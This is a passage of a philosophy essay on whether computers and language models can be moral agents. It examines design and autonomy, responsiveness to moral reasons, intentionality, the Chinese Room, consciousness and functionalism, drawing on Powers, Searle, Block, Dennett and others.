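However, human beings also start out with wants they didn't choose and can't get rid of. Babies want food, warmth and company long before they can reflect on anything, and nobody can reason their way out of disliking pain. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only certain kinds of outside influence, such as engineering, undermine autonomy. But they also say that compulsion doesn't require an intentional agent, so natural selection, which gave us these wants, seems to compel us as much as an engineer compels a robot. If they held instead that compulsion does require such an agent, their argument would no longer apply to a robot whose values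 evolved in a simulation without anyone choosing them, yet that robot seems no freer than one whose values came from an engineer.

Beth still acts for reasons. Suppose that, in her new ambition, she steals Ann's unpublished draft and passes it off as her own. Her desire to succeed and her belief that the draft would help caused the theft in the ordinary way. We would blame the dean, and perhaps not Beth at all, but it is hard to deny that Beth wronged Ann. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is about responsibility, and a moral agent can do wrong without being responsible for it. They could therefore be right about robots and responsibility even if a robot's actions can be its own and can be wrong.

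Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to secret manipulation, but allows that manipulation comes in degrees. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly limits Y's options, so that Y can slander Z or empty his bank account but can't leave him alone. Y may still be responsible if he really wanted to do what he does. It would be different if X tampered with Y's mind so that Y couldn't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. According to Courtenage, designers usually have this deeper influence over machines, because they determine what a machine will want as well as what it can do.

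Courtenage concedes that a machine might have enough freedom to be responsible if its design were sufficiently weak, meaning abstract and high-level, although he isn't sure anyone could specify how weak. Such a threshold is more plausible than the view that any design rules out responsibility. An engineer who gives a machine curiosity and some concern for other people leaves it far more to decide than one who programs it to kill Jones.

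### Genes, upbringing and programs

Powers admits it is puzzling how a programmer's representations could become a computer's own reasons. He sketches an answer by comparing the computer with a child. Parents contribute the DNA, which he calls the child's "software and hardware", and then teach the child lessons that one could write out as instructions. All of this comes from outside, yet children develop intentional states of their own and act on them for moral reasons. He expects what future computers learn and experience to influence them in a similar way. They will never be independent of their blueprint, but he doubts that it will entirely determine what they do.

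The comparison with children is a good answer to anyone who thinks a reason can't be your own if its causes lie outside you, but it doesn't show that computers will come to have reasons of their own. We already know that children come to have them, so we can infer that their genes and lessons didn't prevent it, whereas whether computers will is the question we are trying to answer.

Parents don't write their children's genes, but suppose a couple could, and chose every relevant gene so that their daughter would be kind. She grows up kind, and when she notices that a classmate is lonely, she sits with him at lunch. It would be odd to say that the kindness is her parents' and not hers, so design alone doesn't seem to take her reasons away from her. We might think differently if she sat down beside people like a sleepwalker and kept doing it after they had asked her to leave. Her kindness seems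 to be hers partly because it works together with her other beliefs and desires. She can tell when it is out of place, and she holds back.

By this standard, a computer could own a goal that an engineer gave it, as long as its other beliefs and values could lead it to change or drop the goal. The goal of killing Jones would not qualify if nothing the computer learned about Jones could affect that goal. Powers doesn't propose such a standard, but his comparison needs something like it, because a child who could never reconsider any of her parents' lessons would be a poor example of someone with reasons of her own.

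### Dogs, toddlers and moral reasons

Some agents with reasons of their own are still not moral agents. A dog wants to keep strangers out of the garden, believes that the postman is a stranger, and bites him. A two-year-old wants his sister's toy truck, believes that she will let go of it if he hits her, and hits her. Each acts on a favourable attitude and a matching belief and harms someone, and no engineer gave them their reasons. If Powers's definition were sufficient, the dog and the boy would be moral agents.

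Powers doesn't accept this for the boy, since he thinks small children lack the rational capability for full agency. But his definition doesn't include rational capability. He comes closer to it elsewhere in the paper, where he writes that computers will act on moral reasons and recognise and value other beings as moral patients. He also says he is building on Aristotle and Kant, who both require more than a belief and a desire, but his definition adds little to the causal account and Davidson's.

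The omission creates a problem for his own example. The computer that kills Jones represents where Jones is and that he is to die. Nothing in the description suggests that it represents Jones as someone it could harm, or killing as something that could be wrong. Even if its reasons were entirely its own, it would be no more a moral agent than a toddler with a gun.

Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, describes what the toddler lacks. According to him, philosophers generally think that two capacities are necessary for moral agency and together sufficient. One is the capacity to choose freely, which requires at the very least that the agent directly cause its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man hasn't freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma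 breaks down into four abilities:

- understanding concepts such as good, bad, obligatory and permissible;
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something that warrants it;
- identifying the facts that make one principle relevant and another irrelevant;
- applying the principles correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

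A dog presumably has none of these abilities. The two-year-old may know that hitting is naughty without seeing that pushing his sister off the sofa is naughty for the same reason. Courtenage similarly argues that we excuse children because they don't fully understand what harm is. Himma also thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness. Powers denies this, but the four abilities are worth requiring whether or not Himma is right.

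Someone could have all the relevant moral knowledge and never act on it. A language model can explain what an obligation is, state the principle against harming people, identify the relevant facts of a case and condemn arson. If none of this affected what it did when it controlled a weapon or a bank account, its knowledge would be like that of someone who can recite the highway code but has never learned to drive.

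Some philosophers therefore require that a moral agent be able to respond to moral reasons, that is, to recognise a moral consideration and change what it does because of it. In their later paper, Hakli and Mäkelä include sensitivity to moral reasons among the conditions that people often propose. In their earlier paper, they imagine a robot that wants to do more maths but knows that a child is buried in the neighbour's back yard, and they wonder whether it could see this as a reason to go and help.

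Suppose Jones drops his gun and raises his hands as the computer takes aim. If the computer is responsive to moral reasons, it can treat his surrender as a reason not to shoot. A rule that locked the weapon whenever a camera detected raised hands would save Jones too, but it would let the computer shoot a man too badly wounded to lift his arms. A responsive agent could see that it should spare both men, because neither is a threat any longer.

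The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should aim for something like this in military robots, making them sensitive to the moral considerations that matter in their work and responsive to criticism and blame. The essay predicts that engineers will eventually be able to build such robots, but denies that they would be moral patients, partly because they couldn't feel pain. Responding to criticism would be an advance on the locked weapon. If someone told the robot it should have noticed that the man was wounded, it could look for wounds next time, and perhaps for other signs that a person can no longer fight.

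Responsiveness can't mean always doing the right thing, or no moral agent would ever do wrong. Smith presumably knows that he shouldn't kill Jones. He is a moral agent because he could put the weapon down for that reason, even though he doesn't. Psychopaths are a harder case, because some seem to know the rules but are not moved by them. Himma's conditions would apparently count them as moral agents, while a strict requirement of responsiveness would not.

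Under the repaired definition, A is a moral agent if and only if A can act from its own reasons so as to harm or benefit moral patients, those reasons cause its actions in the right way, and A can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Powers could accept this and keep his general approach, since the additions also concern the agent's own reasons and how they lead to action. But this standard is harder for a machine to meet. The route-planning program would fail it, because the presence of children in the lane could never be a reason for the program to send the lorries another way.

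Children come to meet this standard gradually. At two, a boy stops hitting his sister because his mother has come into the room. At five, he sometimes stops because his sister is crying, and his parents begin to tell him that hitting her was wrong, not only that he mustn't do it again. A machine might also acquire moral agency gradually.

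## Intentional states that belong to the machine

A route-planning program could treat a child in the lane as a reason to turn back only if something in the program was about the child. An engineer could store the word "child" in the program, but the word might be about children only in the way that a word on a road sign is, because people put it there and read it that way. A road sign has no reasons for anything, so Powers has to distinguish the way signs are about things from the way beliefs are.

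### Signs, shovels and thermostats

According to Powers, signs have external intentionality, which comes from the people who make or read them. He thinks tools have it too. The handle of a good shovel is shaped to fit human hands, so in his view the handle is about hands. This connection is easiest to notice when a badly designed handle doesn't fit. Similarly, when a computer displays "Kernel panic!", a warning that the core of its operating system has failed, the words are about the failure because programmers chose them for people to read.

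Internal intentionality belongs to states that are the system's own and can be its reasons for acting, such as Smith's belief that the weapon is within reach. Powers refuses to make philosophers' traditional assumption that only minds have such states and that computers have only external intentionality.

Powers draws on three earlier philosophers, who had different interests. Fred Dretske's example was a simple thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature whether or not anybody looks at it. Powers takes the example to show that all designed objects have a generic aboutness, but a thermostat, unlike a shovel, has a part that changes with the temperature of the room.

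John Searle asked whether a state's being about something depends on an observer. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, follows Searle and gives the example of a thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room. The thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Someone who looks into a yard and wrongly thinks there is a dog there has made a mistake. The thought means something to the person who has it, whereas the reading means something only to people who use thermometers.

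John Haugeland asked where intentionality, or aboutness, comes from. A map's intentionality is derivative because the map borrows its meaning from the people who drew it. Original intentionality isn't borrowed in this way. Haugeland set a high standard for it, requiring the ability to think about such things as one's own thoughts, the difference between truth and error, or norms. Powers adds that an agent can't think about norms and values without original intentionality, and he sees no reason why an agent would have original intentionality without internal intentionality, or the reverse.

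They do seem separable in a chess program, which keeps a record of where the pieces are and uses it to choose moves. The table includes both Powers's own reading of his distinction and a later one.

| Distinction | What decides the matter | The chess program's record of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic or observer-relative | Whether the meaning depends on people who use or interpret the thing | Observer-relative |
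| Original or derivative | Whether the meaning comes from something else that already has it | Derivative, unless the program can think about such things as truth and error |
| Internal or external | Whether the state is the system's own and can be its reason for acting | Possibly internal |
| Internal or external, on the later reading | Whether an inner state makes it useful to explain the system by its beliefs and desires | Internal |

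On the later reading, a system has external intentionality if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps explain what it does. It has internal intentionality if it also has an inner state that makes those explanations work. A shovel would have neither, since ascribing beliefs to it doesn't help explain what it does. A chess program would have both almost automatically. Saying "It thinks your queen is undefended" is a good way to predict its next move, and this works because the program has a record of the queen's position. Machines can meet this standard much more easily than Powers's own.

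The words "internal" and "external" are also misleading because they suggest a difference of place. Powers needs "internal" to mean that a state belongs to the system, and a state can be inside a system without belonging to it. A computer may store the words "Kernel panic!" for years before it displays them, and they are no more its own in its memory than on its screen.

### The Chinese Room

Searle thought no program could give a computer meanings of its own, and in 1980 he published a thought experiment to show it. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it gives in response, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle held that a computer is in the same position because it handles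 symbols by their form, which isn't enough to understand what they mean.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem from Stevan Harnad. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary finds that every definition leads only to more Chinese. The symbols have to connect at some point with something outside language, such as perception. This suggests that a computer with a camera and arms might do better than one without. Searle disagreed, because the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols.

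Powers answers that the argument misses the distinction between internal and external intentionality. In his view, the question is whether a computer has states of its own that cause it to act, not whether it understands the sentences it prints for us. He thinks such states would emerge from the hardware and software without being identical to them.

Powers's distinction also helps with another of Searle's challenges. Searle asked why a computer that developed its own meanings would happen to print English sentences that we understand. Under the distinction, there is no coincidence to explain, because the printed sentences could keep the meanings that programmers gave them, whatever the computer's inner states were about.

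But the Chinese Room argument also applies to what happens inside the computer. The man does the work of the processor, and he understands the notes he makes along the way no better than the answers he hands out. Powers therefore has to say that something other than the man has states of its own, presumably the whole system of man, book and notes. Searle replied to this suggestion by imagining that the man memorises the book and works outdoors, so that the whole system is inside him, and pointed out that the man still doesn't understand Chinese. It isn't absurd to say that the man now has a second set of beliefs that he knows nothing about, but we would need a reason to believe it.

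Powers tries to shift the burden of proof. He asks what evidence could show that a computer's inner states are not meaningful to it, and says he can think of none. But it would be equally hard to prove this about a dishwasher, and few people conclude from that that dishwashers may have reasons.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) suggests a moral version of the room, in which the man inside would respond to moral reasons but wouldn't have moral understanding. Suppose a slip of paper describes a woman trapped in a burning house, and the rules lead the man to copy out an order for the fire brigade. He has helped to save her, but he doesn't know she exists. On Powers's account, he didn't act for a moral reason at all, because none of his states was about her.

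### Thinking as computation

Powers's positive case begins with the computational theory of mind. In Jerry Fodor's version, our thoughts are inner representations structured like sentences, and thinking is transforming them according to their form. For example, someone believes that if it rains the match is off, sees that it is raining, and concludes that the match is off. A computer can draw the same conclusion from the pattern of the symbols, without knowing anything about rain. Powers asks what the moral difference would be if human beings act on representations and computers one day act on representations with the same logical structure.

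One problem is that the theory doesn't imply that every computer thinks. All thinking could be computation even if most computation, such as adding up a supermarket bill, wasn't thinking.

The theory also explains how one thought leads to another better than it explains why a thought is about a particular thing, such as rain. A program that reasons correctly about rain and cancelled matches would reason equally well about fire and cancelled trains if someone relabelled the symbols. Powers himself says that computers preserve meaning because people built them to do so. Haugeland's description of a computational mind as a "semantically interpreted active syntactical system" leaves unclear who interprets the system.

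Powers says computers' representations might one day "mimic" the structure of human mental processes, then says we must dispense with the simulacrum view. But if a computer only mimics our reasons, he is relying on resemblance again. He needs the stronger claim that a state with the right structure and causes is a real belief or desire, which functionalists about the mind accept and Searle rejects.

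Powers doesn't commit to the computational theory over its rivals, such as theories that model the mind as a network of simple connected units. He thinks that under all of these theories, minds and intelligent computers have states that represent things. But a representation in a computer could still belong to someone else.

### A car that stays on the road

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, thought that some machines already had intentions. One of his examples was a self-steering vehicle. Its program forms symbols for features of the landscape, interprets them and uses them to steer, and Simon said it intended to drive along the road and stay on it. Another was a chess machine, which represents the pieces and their positions. He thought its moves showed clearly that it "intends to beat its opponent".

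Suppose the car mistakes a long shadow for a ditch and swerves. We have to mention that the car represented a ditch to explain the swerve. It would have swerved even if nobody had ever looked at its symbols, whereas the words "Kernel panic!" have no effect until somebody reads them. The car's symbols guide its behavior and can misrepresent the road. This seems to be more than external intentionality, even though engineers designed the symbols.

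The chess machine is a weaker example. Suppose the same program were used to play a game about ships and harbours whose rules matched those of chess exactly. The program would go through the same steps, and only its users would know whether it had moved a bishop or a frigate. A camera and a mechanical arm would connect its symbols with the pieces on a particular board, but it might still aim for checkmate without representing the opponent at all.

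Even the car falls short of what a moral agent needs. It might represent a child in the road as an obstacle about a metre high, and brake for her as it would for a cardboard box. Powers says that an agent has to represent moral patients for them to be part of its reasons, but the car, like the computer that kills Jones, needn't represent anyone as someone it could hurt. Simon's examples make it plausible that a machine can have simple intentional states of its own, but they don't show that it can have moral reasons.

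### Whether a reason has to be conscious

The car may lack reasons because it isn't aware of anything, but Powers denies that intentional states require consciousness. He argues that a book has content, since its sentences are about things, yet isn't conscious, so having content can't require consciousness.

This argument fails by his own distinction between internal and external intentionality. A book's intentionality is external, because its content depends on the people who write and read it. A cookbook contains instructions for making soup, but it has no desires or beliefs. The example shows that external intentionality doesn't require consciousness, which hardly anybody doubts. It leaves open whether internal intentionality does.

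*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives a better argument, which depends on distinguishing two senses of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be in it, as with a toothache. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. Semler thinks moral agents obviously need access consciousness but don't need phenomenal consciousness. Nothing about access consciousness rules out computers, since a program can make the same information available to its planning and its memory.

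In one of Semler's examples, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and takes her passport when she goes to Zurich. The belief helps explain why she takes it, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea may want a marker to write on the whiteboard, but feel no longing for it. Drivers brake and steer without noticing every movement. Unlike the book's sentences, these states belong to the agents themselves and cause their actions.

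But Kaitlyn, Thea and the drivers are all conscious people. Semler argues that once we accept that some beliefs, desires and intentions involve no feeling, we can imagine a being that has only states of that kind. This doesn't follow automatically, just as a football team can't bench all its players during a match even though any one of them can sit out. Searle later argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. Kaitlyn's belief would pass this test because she can call it to mind, but a computer's states might not.

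Semler could reasonably answer that Kaitlyn's belief explains why she packed her passport even if she never calls it to mind, so it is hard to see why being able to call it to mind should matter. This makes it plausible that a being without feelings could have beliefs and intentions. Moral reasons may be different, though, and two philosophers who think so have given different explanations.

### Shame, pain and moral zombies

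Himma thinks his two conditions for moral agency presuppose consciousness, partly because it only makes sense to praise, blame, reward or punish a being that can feel things like pride and shame. We might shout at a printer that has ruined a contract, but we don't expect it to feel bad.

Himma is convincing about punishment, but because he ties moral agency to accountability, his argument is about whom we can sensibly hold to account. Semler separates agents that can act wrongly from agents that can also be responsible for acting wrongly. A computer could be an agent that can act wrongly even if Himma is right about which agents can be responsible for it.

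Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility requires consciousness. King and Carruthers argue in *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it. Neil Levy has argued that only access consciousness matters. Madva argues against him in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019) that the feel of experience matters too.

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) challenges Powers more directly. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. A zombie father would comfort his crying son and feel nothing. Véliz regards algorithms as functional moral zombies and argues that a being that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. On this view, an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, with numbers for their importance. If Véliz is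 right, a computer could have beliefs about where Jones was and what would kill him, but it could never spare him because his life mattered.

Véliz also thinks an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. Semler disagrees. Someone who has never lost anybody can still know what grief is. Semler imagines Aleks choosing between two ways home, the quicker of which would injure a bystander. Aleks has to recognise the injury as a reason against going that way, but doesn't have to feel anything about it. Our feelings can also mislead us, and we sometimes have to make a moral decision in spite of them.

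These are good objections to the claim that we need to have had the particular experience in question, but they are less effective against the claim that we need to have had some experience. The person who has never grieved has probably missed a friend or lost a favourite toy. People born unable to feel physical pain can learn that it is wrong to hurt others, but they know what it is like to be frightened or sad.

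Véliz's position has a gap too. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient and still give him a painkiller because he is in pain. Véliz could say that the nurse values his comfort because of what she has felt in the past, but then we need to know what those past feelings contribute that a being couldn't acquire in another way. It would help to find a being that had never felt anything and see whether it could care about right and wrong, but nobody knows how to recognise one.

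### Agents that nobody can wrong

If reasons don't require feelings, a computer could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, as Powers thinks. Floridi and Sanders, who thought this unrealistic, compared such a pure agent to Aristotle's God, which affects the world but which nothing can affect. People can easily affect a computer, for instance by damaging its hardware. Whether the computer is a moral patient depends on whether that damage would be bad for it in a way that counts morally. A being could act for reasons and still have no welfare to harm.

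Many philosophers of group agency think a company can do wrong, as when it dumps waste in a river, without being a moral patient in its own right. The comparison with computers is imperfect because, as Semler points out, a company has conscious members. A computer might contain no consciousness at all.

On a utilitarian theory, a computer without feelings plausibly wouldn't be a moral patient. This is harder to accept on the Kantian theories that Powers also considers. He expects computers to make reasoned moral decisions and recognise the value of others, and a machine that did so would be at least a serious candidate for the kind of rational, autonomous being that Kantians have in mind.

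Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. On that view, it might be wrong to deceive an autonomous computer or rewrite its goals, even if it could never suffer. Powers could reply that a being can act for reasons without being autonomous, and that dogs do. But dogs aren't moral agents, and the abilities they would need to become moral agents are close to the ones Kantians value. The category of moral agents that aren't moral patients is therefore easiest to defend if only feeling makes something a moral patient.

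Such agents might also seem strange to us. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines AI systems that act from morality rather than merely follow moral rules, but have no experiences or felt emotions. Semler concludes that their lack of consciousness would keep them out of some roles in the moral community. For example, a machine could admit that it had broken a promise and put things right, but it couldn't feel the remorse that the other person sometimes wants most.

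### What a chatbot's words are about

Language models are a more pressing case for philosophers than Simon's car, because they produce fluent sentences about almost everything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that these sentences mean nothing, because meaning often depends on a speaker's intentions, which may be implicit, and models can't have them. For example, the "bank" in "She was waiting by the bank" could be a building or the side of a river, and the speaker's intention usually settles which.

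At the other extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend their "Whole Hog Thesis". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans", whose words reflect its own beliefs and desires.

But a chatbot's words could be meaningful even if the chatbot had no beliefs. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that models use a mapping between their inner states and the world to produce words, so the words are really about things in the world. The review replies that this doesn't show that the models have mental states. Powers draws the same distinction between a computer's sentences and its reasons.

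Keshet denies that language models have intrinsic intentionality, and therefore that they can be morally responsible. The argument has roughly three steps:

1. Only an agent whose actions express its commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To have commitments, an agent needs states that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither.

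Keshet supports the last step by describing how the models work. A model takes in text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The system then picks one, often partly at random. Keshet is right that a random pick isn't a choice. But engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and this wouldn't change how the model had represented the text up to that point. So we can learn little from sampling about whether those representations are about anything.

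Keshet's argument depends more on how models are trained. Keshet says that models learn to predict text, a goal that includes nothing about truth or meaning, and therefore learn only statistical patterns. But true beliefs were not the goal of natural selection either, and it produced animals that have them. Keshet's description is also incomplete, because developers then train models further by rewarding the better answers they generate. Neither point shows that models have intentional states, but together they make it hard to rule such states out because of how models are trained.

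Models that also take in pictures or sound might seem to answer Harnad's worry about the dictionary. Keshet notes that they often rely too heavily on text and describe things that aren't in the picture. This is evidence that their connection with the world is weak, but not that they have none, since people also see what they expect to see.

Keshet's strongest example is a model that tells one user that people ought to keep their promises and later helps another justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. A barrister may also argue both sides, but she can usually say which side she believes. If a model had no stable view behind its answers, it would be hard to call any of them its own. But a model's basic design doesn't settle whether it has a stable view, so researchers would have to investigate the particular model.

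In contrast, List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks we have good reasons to see many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. List follows Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in answering the objection that models only fit words together statistically, arguing that accurate beliefs may be useful for predicting words. For example, a system continuing a story about a journey from Prague to Toronto will do better if it represents where the two cities are.

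Some evidence suggests that models do represent such things. List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units in language models that reliably encoded where places are and when things happened. These representations were stable when the researchers reworded the prompts.

A location stored in a model could still be more like the bend in a thermostat's strip than like a belief, since an atlas also contains the position of Toronto. To count as a belief, the representation would have to guide what the model does in pursuit of a goal. List accepts a similar condition. On his account, an intention controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. He sets out what an AI system would need to have free will, but doesn't try to settle whether any current system has it.

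List is also closer to Powers than he may appear. He borrows Dennett's intentional stance, but takes its success in explaining a system as evidence that the system really has beliefs and desires, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes her able to. Powers likewise wants states that really are the computer's reasons. Semler concludes that existing AI systems have no such states, whether beliefs are inner representations or patterns in behaviour. Semler and List agree that a machine could have intentional states, but disagree about whether present machines do.

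*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger claim about language agents, which are systems built around a language model that record their plans and goals in ordinary words. It argues that they satisfy Fodor's theory that we think in sentence-like representations, and adds that "their language of thought is English!" For example, a language agent that books travel might store the sentence "The customer gets claustrophobic and needs an aisle seat", and then pay extra for an aisle seat.

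The sentence gets its meaning from English speakers, just as a sentence in a book does. But a book doesn't act on its sentences, and the agent chose a particular seat because of this one. Searle would say the meaning is still ours. Someone who thinks a belief is simply a state with the right causes and effects could call the sentence one of the agent's own beliefs, at least if the agent would also use it to turn down a window seat or a cramped hotel room.

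## Whether an intentional state is more than a functional state

Someone who calls the travel program's stored sentence a belief because of its causes and effects is a functionalist about intentional states. Functionalists think a belief, desire or intention is whatever inner state plays the right causal role, much as a valve is whatever lets fluid flow one way but not back, whether in a bicycle pump or a heart. This is a problem for Powers, who distinguishes what a computer can do from whether it has intentional states of its own. If intentional states are functional states, a computer with the right functions has them, and the distinction seems to fail.

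It collapses only if "function" means the same thing both times. Functional capacities, such as navigating or diagnosing, belong to a whole system. A functional state is something inside the system, which we identify by what brings it about and what it goes on to cause. Two systems could have the same capacities but very different inner states. That leaves three claims to keep apart:

- **Behaviour is enough.** Anything that acts, and would act, just as a thinker does has beliefs and intentions.
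- **Inner roles are enough.** A thinker also needs inner states that affect one another and its behaviour as beliefs and intentions do, but it needs nothing more.
- **Function is not enough.** A thinker needs something further, such as consciousness, a certain history or a living brain.

Functional capacities would guarantee intentional states only if behaviour were enough.

### A machine that looks up its answers

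In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out "father", which it ranked above "everybody", and asked what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), uses the story to show how easily a human judge can be mistaken. He therefore offers the behaviourist a better definition, which needs no judge and counts a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it.

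Philosophers already had arguments against defining mental states by behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream will take a cone she is offered only if she believes it holds ice cream and not axle grease, so we can't say how a desire makes people behave without mentioning their beliefs. A perfect actor could also behave as if he were in pain without feeling any. But Block noticed that the actor example doesn't work against defining intelligence by behaviour, because it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it.

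Block's own counterexample is a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further reply, it finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and does the same. Block thinks this machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, although it could talk about grief or tax law for an hour. Nobody could build it, because even if there were only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the list would contain 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the behaviourist is defining what intelligence is, so an imaginary machine can still refute the definition.

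The machine lacks the organisation that beliefs give a mind. A woman who believes a bridge is shut uses this belief to choose a route, warn a friend and explain why she was late. If she learns the bridge has reopened, she will change her route and her advice. In the machine, the warning and the explanation would be separate lines that a programmer wrote, and nothing would connect them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its conversation might well reveal this, since programmers who finished the list last year couldn't have known what happened this morning. But a behaviourist would still have to accept that a machine with a perfect list could think.

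Block imagines that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films, and then learn that their minds process information quite differently from ours. One mind might store facts as English sentences, for example, while another translates them into an artificial language that makes it easier to draw conclusions. Block accepts that Martians who differed from us in this way would still be intelligent.

The lookup machine therefore counts against the claim that behaviour is enough for a mind, but not against the claim that inner causal roles are enough. Block doubts the second claim too. He imagines a body that a network of little people operates from inside, copying the causal roles of our mental states. If this body has no mind, inner roles aren't enough either. The lookup machine shows that inner differences can matter even if they don't affect behaviour, contrary to a common functionalist reply.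 A functionalist can still point out that the little people preserve the causal roles, whereas the lookup machine's list doesn't.

### Two kinds of functionalist

Writers on moral machines often use "functionalist" in another sense. Behdadi and Munthe call Floridi and Sanders functionalists for defining moral agency by behaviour and reactions. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes this functionalism about moral agency from functionalism about intentional states.

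His example is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who behaves much as a human officer would. Functionalists about moral agency count Data as a moral agent because he functions like one, and most of them don't think he also needs intentional states. Some add that the crew must treat him as a moral agent. An intentional-state functionalist can require Data to have real beliefs and intentions, and will say he has them if his inner states play the right roles.

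Gudmunsen thinks Powers and Christian List are functionalists in both senses, because both require a moral agent to have intentional states and think a machine could have them. This fits List, who holds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that agency can have biological, electronic or social "hardware". Powers is less committed to functionalism. He looks for a computer's reasons among the states that cause its behaviour, as a functionalist would, but he never says that playing a causal role is all there is to being a belief. A functionalist can agree with him that such states aren't identical to the hardware and software, because a role is distinct from whatever fills it, just as the post of treasurer is distinct from the woman who holds it.

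Gudmunsen recommends that functionalists about moral agency become functionalists about intentional states too, partly to defend against an objection. If scientists concluded that only brains have beliefs, philosophers who had declined to say what beliefs are would struggle to answer an opponent who insisted that only a being with real beliefs can respond to moral reasons. This is a reason to want functionalism about intentional states to be true, but it isn't evidence for it. The evidence has to come from theories of what makes a state a belief, or what makes it about one thing rather than another.

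### Predictions and maps

Dennett's test for whether a machine has beliefs is the easiest to pass, since it requires only that ascribing beliefs reliably predicts and explains what the machine does. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a reprint of his 1997 essay, applies this test to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to take a stray pawn, which its designers would never have dared to try. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue, not its designers, beat Kasparov, just as Kasparov's wins belong to him and not to his teachers.

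But Dennett doesn't think Deep Blue could deserve blame. It can't cheat or wrongly refuse to throw a game to save someone's life, because it knows only about chess. Even a version that knew more about the world would need beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, which Dennett also requires of HAL. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, which is a kind of self-monitoring, but its designers built this in and the machine can't examine or change it. Dennett thinks further layers of software could in principle provide the missing abilities, though building them would be a far larger project than building Deep Blue. He therefore requires more functions for blame, not something beyond function.

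Block's machine is a problem for Dennett's theory. We could predict the machine's side of a conversation quite well by supposing that it had beliefs, so if prediction is all that matters, it has them. In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Nye and Yoldas develop the theory in a way that helps, stressing that a true believer's states, unlike a thermostat's, combine with many other states to explain many kinds of behaviour.

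Nye and Yoldas use the theory of success semantics to explain how such states get their content. Roughly, a state represents that P if, together with the system's goals, it causes behaviour that would achieve those goals if P were true. Suppose one of Mary's states causes her to turn down a friend's spare desk when she wants exactly one desk in her room, and causes her to go to her room when she wants to write a letter. Both actions would achieve her goals if there were already a desk in the room, so the state represents that there is one.

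The theory explains representations in terms of goals, so it must explain some goals without mentioning representations. On this theory, satisfying a basic desire ends the desire and makes you more likely to do the same thing next time. Eating cherries ends a craving for cherries. A punch in the stomach may end it too, but the punch doesn't satisfy the craving, because it doesn't make you more likely to seek a punch next time.

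By this standard, a chess program doesn't really represent a captured piece, because its states never combine with goals outside chess. Nye and Yoldas thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that any AI system of the time was flexible enough to have true intentional states. Today's agents are harder to judge, since one agent may answer a letter, book a flight and repair a program. But it may not use the same states in all of these tasks. A separate routine could handle each one, much as separate lines handle each remark in Block's machine.

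Other philosophers think of beliefs as inner representations that guide action, which Fred Dretske called "maps by which we steer". A wolf tracking a lame caribou sees, hears and smells it, combines these signals into one representation, roughly of easy prey, and acts on that representation. Following the philosopher Kendy Hess, Gudmunsen takes such a representation to be an information-bearing state that the system builds inside itself from what it has gathered about the world. He thinks artificial systems meet these conditions easily. Simon's self-steering car seems to be an example. Block's machine only finds the next line to type, without building a representation of anything.

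### History and biology

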